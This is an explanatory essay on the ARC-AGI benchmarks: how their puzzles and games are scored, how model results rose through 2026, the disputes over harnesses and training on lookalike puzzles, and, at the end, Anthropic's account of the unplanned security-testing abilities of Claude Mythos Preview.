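The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the private puzzles with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Language models did worse. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although developers had scaled up their models more than 10,000-fold in between.

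In December 2024, OpenAI gave ARC Prize access to a preview of its new model o3. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The larger run generated about 57 million tokens (words or fragments of words) per puzzle. ARC Prize now estimates that the smaller run cost $26 per puzzle and the larger run $4,560, compared with about $5 for a person to do the same work.

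OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on about 300 of the public training puzzles, three-quarters of the total. The rules allowed this because the public puzzles exist to teach the format, but ARC Prize had no version of the model that hadn't been trained on them to compare it with. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model and scored 53% at its medium setting.

ARC Prize attributed the jump to reasoning at the time of the test. A model that answers immediately retrieves and applies a procedure it learned in training. It may have procedures for counting objects and for finding the largest, but a new puzzle requires it to combine them in a way it has never seen. A reasoning model first writes out its working, called a *chain of thought*. On the invented puzzle, it could write down the guess that the answer is always three blue cells, check it against the second pair,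 discard it and try counting objects instead. In doing so, the model learns in context from its own working.

ARC puzzles suit this method because a model can check its guesses against the examples. More reasoning does not always help, though. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while the company's more expensive Deep Think mode used 138,000 on the same puzzle. ARC Prize also guessed that o3 searched through many chains of thought while a second model judged which were promising, much as AlphaZero searches through moves. OpenAI had not disclosed how o3 worked.

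*Test-time training* changes the network's weights during the test. A typical program takes the example pairs from one puzzle, hides the answer to one of them, and trains the network to produce that answer from the other pairs. A puzzle typically has only three pairs, so the program makes more by rotating the grids or swapping colours. The network then answers the real question, and the program restores the original weights before the next puzzle. A team called the ARChitects won the 2024 competition this way, scoring 53.5% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

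CompressARC, a network by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is the best evidence that a system can learn a rule during the test. It has only 76,000 weights, which start out random for every puzzle, though its designers built some assumptions about grids into its structure. It trains only on that puzzle's examples, for about 20 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and about 4% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

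### ARC-AGI-2, from 3% to 95.8%

ARC-AGI-1 had known weaknesses by the time o3 was tested on it. Together, the entries to the 2020 competition had solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly by brute force, so about half the test did not require much reasoning. The organisers had also used the same 100 private puzzles in four competitions and given out some 10,000 scores, and entrants could learn a little about the hidden puzzles from each score.

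ARC-AGI-2 puzzles combine several rules. In one, the solver has to cut out a framed area, resize the coloured objects outside it and fit each into the hole with the same shape. In another, the position of each object depends on where the previous one went, so the solver has to carry out every step in order. Early scores were much lower than on ARC-AGI-1. In May 2025 the ARChitects' system scored 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 56% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise.

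The recovery took about a year. The 2026 scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of the models it has tested. The December 2025 score comes from ARC Prize's analysis of that year's competition (ARC Prize, 2025).

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – |
| December 2024 | o3 preview | 75.7% (87.5% with 172 times the computing) | – |
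| May 2025 | o3, medium setting | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

GPT-6.2's score is far above the 66% that volunteers managed, and equivalent to failing 5 puzzles out of 120.

ARC Prize's annual competition on the data-science site Kaggle is for small systems that must run without an internet connection, so they cannot consult commercial models, which run on large data centres. In 2026 each entry had four graphics processors and 12 hours, according to *ARCANA* (2026), which describes a system built to those limits. The 2025 winners, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of the chip company NVIDIA, competed as NVARC and scored 24.03% on the private puzzles with a model of 4 billion weights, at 20 cents per puzzle.

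ARC Prize announced the 2026 results on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, working with the Fields Model Initiative, an Austrian non-profit project, came first of 3,543 teams with 91.25%, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Three other teams passed 85%, the threshold for a grand prize that nobody had won before.

The competition result is in some ways more informative than the commercial scores. The private puzzles never pass through a company's servers, so they are much less likely to have leaked into training data. The winners have also published their code, so outsiders can examine how the system works and what it was trained on.

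### Learning the rule or having practised it

ARC Prize itself doubts that the scores measure learning during the test. It wrote in December 2025 that models were overfitting to its puzzles, "either incidentally or intentionally, we cannot tell". The models do solve new puzzles, but perhaps only because they trained on similar ones. This differs from the usual kind of overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones.

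The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how such training could work. A developer asks a model to invent puzzles in the ARC format and solve them. A program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The improved model then invents and solves more puzzles, and repeating this cycle can produce millions of them.

Suppose that every ARC puzzle combined three steps in order, each drawn from the same 100 basic operations, such as counting, mirroring or filling in a shape. There would be 100 × 100 × 100, or one million, possible rules, and a developer who generated several million practice puzzles at random would cover nearly all of them. The private puzzles would still contain grids that nobody had seen, but a model trained on the practice puzzles would already have encountered almost every rule and would use the examples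 only to identify which one applied. Real puzzles vary in many more ways, so practice puzzles would cover a smaller share of the rules, but a model that can reason can also solve puzzles whose rules differ slightly from those in its training.

Gemini 3 Deep Think had clearly seen ARC material in training. When ARC Prize tested it, the prompt gave the grids as numbers from 0 to 9 and did not mention ARC or say which number stood for which colour. The model's reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the correct ARC colours. This does not show that Google generated puzzles to train on, because the public puzzles and their colour code are widely available online, and knowing the code does not solve a puzzle. ARC Prize says it does not know how much overfitting has helped.

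We know more about the small systems because their makers publish their methods. The 2025 winners relied heavily on training with puzzles that resemble the test's. NVARC released a set of 103,000 synthetic puzzles and another of 3.2 million augmented ones, and combined training on them with test-time training. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a still narrower system, a network of 75 million weights trained only on ARC data for a few hours on one chip. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles on ARC-AGI-1, against 82.8% for o3's cheaper run on the same set, but only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Since the network can't do anything except ARC puzzles, a high score on ARC-AGI-1 cannot by itself be evidence of a general learner.

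Lookalike training does not always work. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) covers about 25 short experiments that trained a small model on different mixtures of real and synthetic puzzles, up to 97,113 of them. The trained versions solved between 1 and 3 of 18 test grids, and the untrained model solved 2. Test-time training alone solved 3. On 30 synthetic puzzles that the researchers had held back, test-time training raised the number solved from 2 to 6. These samples are tiny, and a large company could use far more practice puzzles and a much better model. But the experiments suggest that training on many similar puzzles isn't enough to explain the 2026 scores, and that the quality of the practice and the ability of the model both matter.

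### Is AI reasoning limited to subjects it knows?

In April 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation argued from its puzzles that AI reasoning was reliable only in subjects, such as programming, that the model's training had covered well and that had an exact way to check answers. On this view a model's reasoning, unlike a human's, is tied to its knowledge. This overstates the difference, since a lawyer also reasons better about contracts than about chemistry, but a lawyer can still solve an ARC puzzle at first sight.

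The results since then mostly fit the two conditions, and they show that the conditions cover a wide range of tasks. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the competition's organisers pointed to Levent Alpöge's proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematics also meets both conditions. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues still described machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" as science fiction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis may not count as such innovation, but few readers of their account would have expected one within a year. The organisers now say that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalised them, and they are designing their next test around inventing new ideas.

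A small experiment from July 2026 supports the original claim more directly. It used Witness, a private collection of puzzle games kept by the researcher Guanghan Ning. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. This fits the idea that its skill depends on practice with similar games.

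The claim is hard to refute because whenever a model succeeds at something unexpected, people can say afterwards that its training must have covered the subject. A proper test would measure that coverage first and then predict the result, which outsiders cannot do for commercial models.

### Applying the checks to the puzzle scores

The result of the novelty check depends on the system. CompressARC passes because it had no prior training. NVARC's winning system had trained on a very large number of similar puzzles, so it was applying an already trained skill to new puzzles. Whether the commercial models pass is unknown. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of games without instructions, so at that point skill with the grid puzzles had not carried over far.

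Models and people get the same two to five examples for each puzzle, which makes the comparison of their experience during the test unusually fair. Their preparation before the test is unequal. The volunteers had completed a short tutorial on the interface, whereas a commercial model may have worked through millions of puzzles.

Nobody tells the models the rule, so they usually have to find it themselves. But some of the highest scores from late 2025 and early 2026 relied on a harness. Poetiq's harness, which ARC Prize verified, had Gemini 3 Pro refine its answers repeatedly. This raised its ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Imbue (2026), an AI company, had models write programs and improve them by mutation and selection. It reached 95% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, though on the public puzzles. In both cases, people supplied the search method and the model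 supplied the candidate rules. ARC Prize lists such systems separately from plain models.

An older study gives less favourable evidence on reliability. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 a set of 480 easier ARC-style puzzles and asked for the rule as well as the answer. At medium reasoning effort, o3 got 77.1% right, slightly more than the human participants' 73%. But the models' rules often relied on incidental features of the numbers used to represent colours. In the invented puzzle above, blue is 1, red 2, green 3, yellow 4 and grey 5. The rule "use the colour with the lowest number" fits both examples but gives four red cells on the test grid instead of four grey ones. People would be unlikely to consider that rule because they see colours, not numbers.

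When Beger and colleagues showed the same puzzles as pictures instead of numbers, o3's score fell to 5.6%, or 29.2% when it could also write and run code, so its skill was not robust to the change in format. Some of the loss was in perception. The models often described the intended rule correctly but drew the grid wrong, so the picture scores understate how often they worked out the rule. All three models date from 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 may do much better.

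Neither ARC-AGI-1 nor ARC-AGI-2 measures whether a solver retains what it learns. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the last one doesn't help, and test-time training normally discards the adjusted weights after each answer.

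## ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

Every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle came with worked examples, so a solver knew what kind of answer to give and could check a guess before submitting it. The ARC Prize Foundation left out the examples in its next test, ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026. The test consists of 135 small video games, and players aren't told the rules or the goal. They learn what the buttons do by pressing them and find out what the goal is when they win.

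The foundation set up its own studio to make the games, and its developers often found it harder to think of new games than to program them. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and, as with the puzzles, withholds the rest. It uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and 55 "fully private" ones for its annual competition. The public games are easier for both people and AI, and the hidden games mostly work differently. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation had published about ten puzzles for each one it withheld, which gave AI developers plenty of material to train on.

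### How a game works

Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. An AI gets the same short message at the start of every game: "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest of the message explains how to send an action.

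An invented example opens with an orange square, a blue L-shape and the grey outline of an L lying on its side. The player tries four keys and finds that each moves the square in a different direction. When the square bumps into the L, the L turns 90 degrees, and the level ends once the L matches the outline. The next level adds a wall and a white cell that opens the wall when the square stands on it. A player who understood that the L has to match the outline only needs to discover what the white cell does, while one who cleared the first level by bumping into things at random has to start again.

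The real games also start with an easy level, and later levels combine old mechanics with new ones. Like the grid puzzles, they require only what a small child knows, which here includes gravity and creatures that chase things. The designers used no letters, numbers or pictures of real things, and no conventions such as green for "go".

They also avoided copying existing video games, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes a rule they used to keep their own games from being too similar. Suppose the programs that play two games are 400 and 600 lines long. If a single program of 500 lines or fewer could play both, the foundation considers the games too similar. A program that presses buttons at random should clear a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, except on opening levels. Random play clears the first level of one public game, ls20, about once in 355 tries.

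Ten members of the public tried each game at a testing centre in San Francisco, with no instructions and only one attempt. Each person played about nine games in a 90-minute session and was paid at least $115, plus $5 for each game they finished. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. The foundation considered only those of the 414 candidate games that at least two of the ten players completed on their own, and many of those were completed by six or more.

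ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least one person can solve each game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average tester would have scored 48%. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* puts the human score reliably above 90%, but this may confuse the share of games that people can solve with a typical person's score.

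### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many actions a player needs to figure out and win a game it has not seen before. Thinking between actions is not counted. ARC Prize chose this measure because a machine that tries everything will use far more actions than a person who forms an idea and tests it.

For each level, the foundation ranks the people who finished it by their number of actions and takes the middle one as the human baseline. If there are two in the middle, it takes the slower. The AI's score for the level is:

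level score = min(1.15, baseline actions ÷ AI actions)²

A level the AI does not finish scores zero. Each game's score is the average of its level scores weighted by level number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, because the early levels are easy. The overall result is the average across all games.

Suppose a game has five levels with baselines of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions. An AI finishes the first four and fails the last.

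| Level | Baseline | AI's actions | Level score | Weight | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 2 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 50 | not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 15 | 7.03 |

The AI scores 7.03 ÷ 15, or 46.9%. A cap prevents an AI from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the others. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, here 10 ÷ 15, or 66.7%. If the AI had finished the first four levels in half the baseline number of actions, each would have scored 1.15², or about 1.32. The weighted average would have been 88%, and the cap would have reduced it to 66.7%.

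ARC Prize softened the scoring soon after the launch. In March, the baseline was the second-best player, and an AI got no extra credit for beating it. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* criticised that limit at the time. The version of the paper dated 20 April uses the current baseline, which is the middle player, and the 1.15 limit. If five people finish a level in 10, 12, 18, 20 and 30 actions and an AI takes 18, the AI scores (12 ÷ 18)², or 44%, under the March rules and 100% under the April rules.

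Some critics thought ARC Prize had designed the scoring to produce low numbers. Because the scoring squares the ratio of baseline actions to the AI's actions, an AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The foundation argues that without squaring, an AI that needed twice as many actions as people would get 50%, and the test would be worse at separating near-human play from clumsy play.

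The foundation also stops a run when the AI has used five times the human number of actions on a level, because a full test costs tens of thousands of dollars. It calls the effect on scores negligible because a level finished that slowly would earn less than 4% anyway. But this underestimates the effect on a slow learner, since an AI stopped on level 2 never reaches the later levels, which are worth more.

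We therefore can't tell from a very low score how close a model came to understanding a game. A score near 100% is easier to interpret, because an AI must finish almost every level in about as few actions as the median human who finished it.

### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

When the test came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the semi-private games, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. In a preview competition the previous summer, a small neural network from Tufa Labs had scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It learned by trial which actions changed the picture, then tried those in search of a winning sequence. The games were different, so the scores can't be compared directly, but there was little sign at the time that leading language models did better than educated guessing.

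The table lists some later scores. ARC Prize does not state the harness for every entry in its running list, so the last column gives it only where it is known.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score, semi-private games | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
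| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Keeps the model's reasoning |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% | Not stated |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

The list gives GPT-6 as 99.95%, which matches the harness that keeps the model's reasoning, so the later entries probably come from similar settings.

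Smaller and cheaper models did not make the same jump. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.81% and Meta's Muse Spark Open 0.42%. Some of these models are good at the older grid puzzles. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, so skill at the puzzles does not automatically transfer to the games.

### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 went wrong

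ARC Prize can replay every game action by action alongside the model's explanations. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 runs by two models from the spring of 2026, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. AI coding tools compared each run with a written solution to the game, and people checked the findings.

Most often, a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket the right way and dip it in paint to copy a target. Opus 4.7 identified by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another dipped it, but it never combined the two actions, and it scored zero.

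The models also mistook unfamiliar mechanics for those of games in their training data, such as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong, and used their actions to test the wrong game's rules. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a key-matching game, as the brick-breaking game Breakout. People make the same mistake, but they usually drop the comparison when the game behaves differently.

In some runs, a model cleared a level using a wrong theory of the game. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions using the theory that a click teleported its character. Nothing in that level contradicted the theory. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

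Opus 4.7 settled on a theory quickly and acted on it even when it was wrong, while GPT-5.5 came up with more ideas, including correct ones, but did not commit to any of them. In one game, GPT-5.5 described the mirror effect needed to solve the puzzle, then went back to considering whether the game was Tetris, Frogger or the Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize read this as a weakness of the model, and some of it probably was, but a harness that discarded the model's earlier reasoning could produce the same behaviour.

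### The dispute over the harness

ARC Prize put as little software as possible around the models it tested, partly because such software, called a harness, can help on one game and not on another. While developing the test, it had outside researchers build harnesses using three public games, then tried the harnesses on games the researchers had not seen. A team at Duke University built one that lets the model write Python code to search through its past moves. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0.0% on another game, BP35.

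The foundation concluded that the models could read the grid and use the controls, and that a harness tuned to some games does not carry over to others. The first conclusion seems right, but the second is less certain because the harness apparently did carry over to at least one new game, TR87, which was not among the three the researchers had started from. Still, a harness can contain almost any amount of human help. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions.

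Chollet argues, according to eWeek's summary, that elaborate prompts and scaffolding are human intelligence that the model merely carries out. The official leaderboard therefore used the same plain harness for every model, without tools. Harnesses built for the games went on a separate community list.

In July OpenAI objected that the plain harness was also a choice, and one that handicapped its models. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, although it had worked out solutions to open problems in mathematics and finished the game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI found two causes in the harness:

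- It deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and the short notes it had written with them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh each turn.
- It dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. On a long run, the model lost sight of its own early experiments.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it already uses in its own products. *Retained reasoning* lets the model see its earlier thoughts. *Compaction* summarises the model's record when it grows too long, instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

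The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared OpenAI's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's official 30.2%. The two scores are not comparable because OpenAI's comes from the public games and Opus 5's from the harder semi-private ones. In the same plain harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the two settings had raised its semi-private score in the same proportion as its public score, it would have reached about 22%, below Opus 5.

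A worse problem with the public games is that anybody can study them before building a system to play them. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where authors report their own scores, a coding agent by Sergey Rodionov scored 99.0% on the public games in mid-July at a cost of $400. It writes a working Python copy of each game, checks the copy against what has happened so far, and plans its moves in the copy. That same month, the best official score on the hidden games was 30%. Some of the gap comes from the harness and some from the games, but the two scores don't show how much each contributes. Tools alone were not enough, since a general-purpose agent that ARC Prize adapted to the games, with memory and the ability to run code, had scored only 5.2% in May.

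Chollet accepted most of OpenAI's complaint. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that companies with different settings would not compete on equal terms, but thought this acceptable if they reported the settings and the cost. This distinction is sensible because a person who plays a game for ten minutes remembers why they made their last move, and a test that removes this memory from a model measures something other than how well it learns.

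### GPT-6 Astra's games

ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the plain one "Standard" and the one that retains reasoning and summarises long records "Provider Adapter". ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort on the semi-private games.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
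|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

GPT-6 Astra did better with no extra reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. More reasoning usually made runs cheaper because, as Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) explains, Astra then needed far fewer steps to get the same result.

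OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and mentioned the different harness in a footnote. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, and admitted that TNW's own coverage had made the same mistake. That is still an eightfold improvement in about two months.

TNW also reported that an early draft of the announcement had given 98.6% instead of 99.9%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, described OpenAI's shifting figures as "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests until the number improves. On this test, the change may simply reflect OpenAI's stated policy of reporting the best result at any effort level, since both figures appear in ARC Prize's table at different levels. The change added 1.3 points to a score that was already close to the maximum.

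ARC Prize had wrongly predicted that models would still need more actions than people even after the models could finish the games. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation observed that once a leading model figures out how a game works, it uses about as few actions as a person, so results tend to be all or nothing.

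The comparison favours Astra in one respect, because the scoring rules don't count thinking and it can think for as long as it likes before each action. The human players had about 20 minutes per game and a cash bonus for each game they finished, which gave them a reason to press a key and see what happened. The rules probably explain some of why Astra used fewer actions, but they can't explain how it finished nearly every level.

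People are much cheaper than AI on these games. The $18,817 run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, plus the $5 bonus. This gap may not last long, because the price of a given AI ability has been falling quickly.

Astra's notes are some of the best evidence of how it played. It wrote them in a shorthand with a symbol for each part of the game. In a game with parts that lengthen and shorten, one line of its plan was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", meaning lengthen the colour 8 part to three cells, then shorten the colour 10 part to two. In another game it recorded the turn number, its position, whether it was carrying anything and which way it was facing. Earlier models also kept notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's more exact.

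The foundation tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way. When it met enemies, it added a program for fighting, then one that predicted where the patrols would go, and another that checked these predictions against the screen. This run shows what the model can do with tools, but it is a poor comparison with people because the human testers had no computer or notepad.

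### Did the models practise on similar games?

In the spring, ARC Prize had already identified the obvious way to cheat, which it calls "domain-specific overfitting". A game in this format is a short program, so a company could have a coding model write thousands of them and train on them. Similar training on lookalike tasks probably raised the ARC-AGI-2 scores.

Chollet has accused OpenAI of this with ARC-AGI-2. In a passage that wjfox and funkervogt reproduce in the online forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, he estimates that OpenAI spent "tens of millions" on computing in 2025 to train models for that benchmark with generated puzzles. He calls the method "preemptive brute forcing" because it amounts to guessing every possible task in advance.

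OpenAI has said that the two harness settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. That leaves open which games the model saw in training, which nobody outside the company can check. In its account of Astra, ARC Prize does not accuse OpenAI of training on lookalike games, and it treats the result as a real advance.

Circumstantial evidence suggests that the high scores reflect more than practice on similar games. The hidden games were designed to differ from the 25 public ones, so training games modeled on the public set would miss many of the hidden games' mechanics. Practice on similar games also doesn't easily explain why small models score so low. Training on ARC puzzles alone had lifted a network of 75 million weights to 76% on ARC-AGI-1, yet Claude Haiku 5.5, a vastly larger network, scored only 2.82% on the games in October, nine days after the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 72.44%.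 Anthropic may have trained only its larger models on games, but the simpler explanation is that the games require a general ability that the small models lack.

OpenAI also cites evidence from outside the test: GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. But the model had surely read a great deal about the first Slay the Spire, so the sequel was only modestly new to it, unlike a game that shares no rules with any other.

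ARC Prize's 2026 competition addresses some of these doubts. It has a track for ARC-AGI-3 and a final year of the ARC-AGI-2 track, which share $2 million in prizes. Entries on the ARC-AGI-3 track play the fully private games, and entrants must publish their code to win prize money, as in earlier years. The competition does not show what the commercial models practised on.

### A milestone, but not general intelligence

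Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people would look back on Astra as the point when AGI arrived. ARC Prize had said in advance that it would count ARC-AGI-3 as beaten when an AI matched human efficiency on private games it was seeing for the first time. Astra did this on the semi-private half. In the same announcement, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, described the result as "effectively reaching human parity" on the test.

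The foundation nevertheless declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove this. The games are small and turn-based. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a definite solution that a player can find in a few minutes. Opening a restaurant has none of these features. Nobody tells the owner when the task is complete, and customers may respond differently to the same action on different days.

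Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, reached a similar verdict in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He was impressed that Astra built explicit models of the games, an approach he has urged AI developers to take for years, but thought the key unknown was how robust the ability is. He expected problems with open-ended real-world tasks and the best results in fields where a computer can check the answer. The games meet that condition, since a player always knows when a level ends.

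The result is still important, because Chollet had committed himself beforehand rather than deciding afterwards whether the test was too narrow. When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, he said that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The improvement came within six months. Pixel Magazine reports that after Astra he described progress as twice as fast as he had expected and brought forward his AGI forecast. ARC Prize is now considering how to test whether an AI can improve itself or make open-ended inventions.

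### Does this count as learning an untrained skill?

ARC-AGI-3 is a cleaner test of novelty than any earlier version in the series. The hidden games share few mechanics with the public ones, and the foundation's testers were the first to play most of them. It is not known whether the leading models practised on generated games of the same type. If they did, they learned during training how to approach an unfamiliar game, and learned only the details of each game during the test. Even then, working out a new game's rules in a few minutes is something no trained AlphaZero player can do.

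This is the strongest evidence so far that an AI system can learn a new game from little experience. AlphaZero needed 44 million games of chess, whereas Astra completed most levels in fewer actions than the median person who finished them. A fair comparison would also count everything Astra learned before the test, but the human testers had decades of prior experience too, and many had played video games.

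Astra also found the solutions itself. Neither harness in the main results contains hints about the games, and the Provider Adapter supplies only the model's own earlier thoughts. The designers of the Duke harness and of the agents on the community list decided for the model that it should write code to search its history or build a copy of the game, so they deserve part of the credit for those scores.

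Astra's scores were stable under some changes but not others. In the Provider Adapter, changing the amount of reasoning hardly affected them, and all six runs fell between 96.7% and 99.9%. Switching to the Standard harness lowered the score by at least 36 points. Scores there were also erratic, because Astra did worse with a little reasoning than with none. The games contain no chance events and no opponent looking for weaknesses, so the results provide little evidence about whether the skill would withstand the kind of attack that beat KataGo.

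Remembering what was learned matters within each game, unlike in the grid puzzles, because later levels build on earlier ones and count more toward the score. The harness dispute was largely about whether a model could remember its own reasoning for a few minutes. With that memory restored, the leading models carried what they learned from level to level. The test does not require them to remember anything from one game to the next, or to remember a game the following day.

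## Claude Mythos: hacking skill its maker says it did not train

Anthropic says that Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model it announced on 7 April 2026, finished training with a hacking ability that the company had not aimed for. The model could find unknown security flaws in widely used software and write programs that exploited them. Instead of offering it to the public, Anthropic gave access to selected companies and open-source developers so that they could repair their software before other models gained similar abilities.

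### What Anthropic claimed

Security specialists distinguish between finding a flaw and exploiting it. A flaw is a mistake in a program that could let somebody misuse the program. An *exploit* is a program or input that takes advantage of a flaw, for example by making a browser run a stranger's code. Writing an exploit is usually harder than finding a flaw, because many flaws only cause a crash.

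In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," meaning both finding flaws and exploiting them. They work with Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities. They attribute the skill to general improvements in programming, reasoning and the ability to work for long periods without supervision. Researchers call a skill *emergent* when it appears as models improve although nobody trained for it specifically.

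The word "explicitly" limits the claim to what Anthropic was aiming for. It does not rule out programming exercises in which the model had to repair insecure code, or security material in the training data. The web contains thousands of descriptions of old flaws, and Carlini and colleagues themselves credit language models with an "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs". A newsletter article, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, went further than Anthropic had and reported that the company didn't train the model "on security-related tasks".

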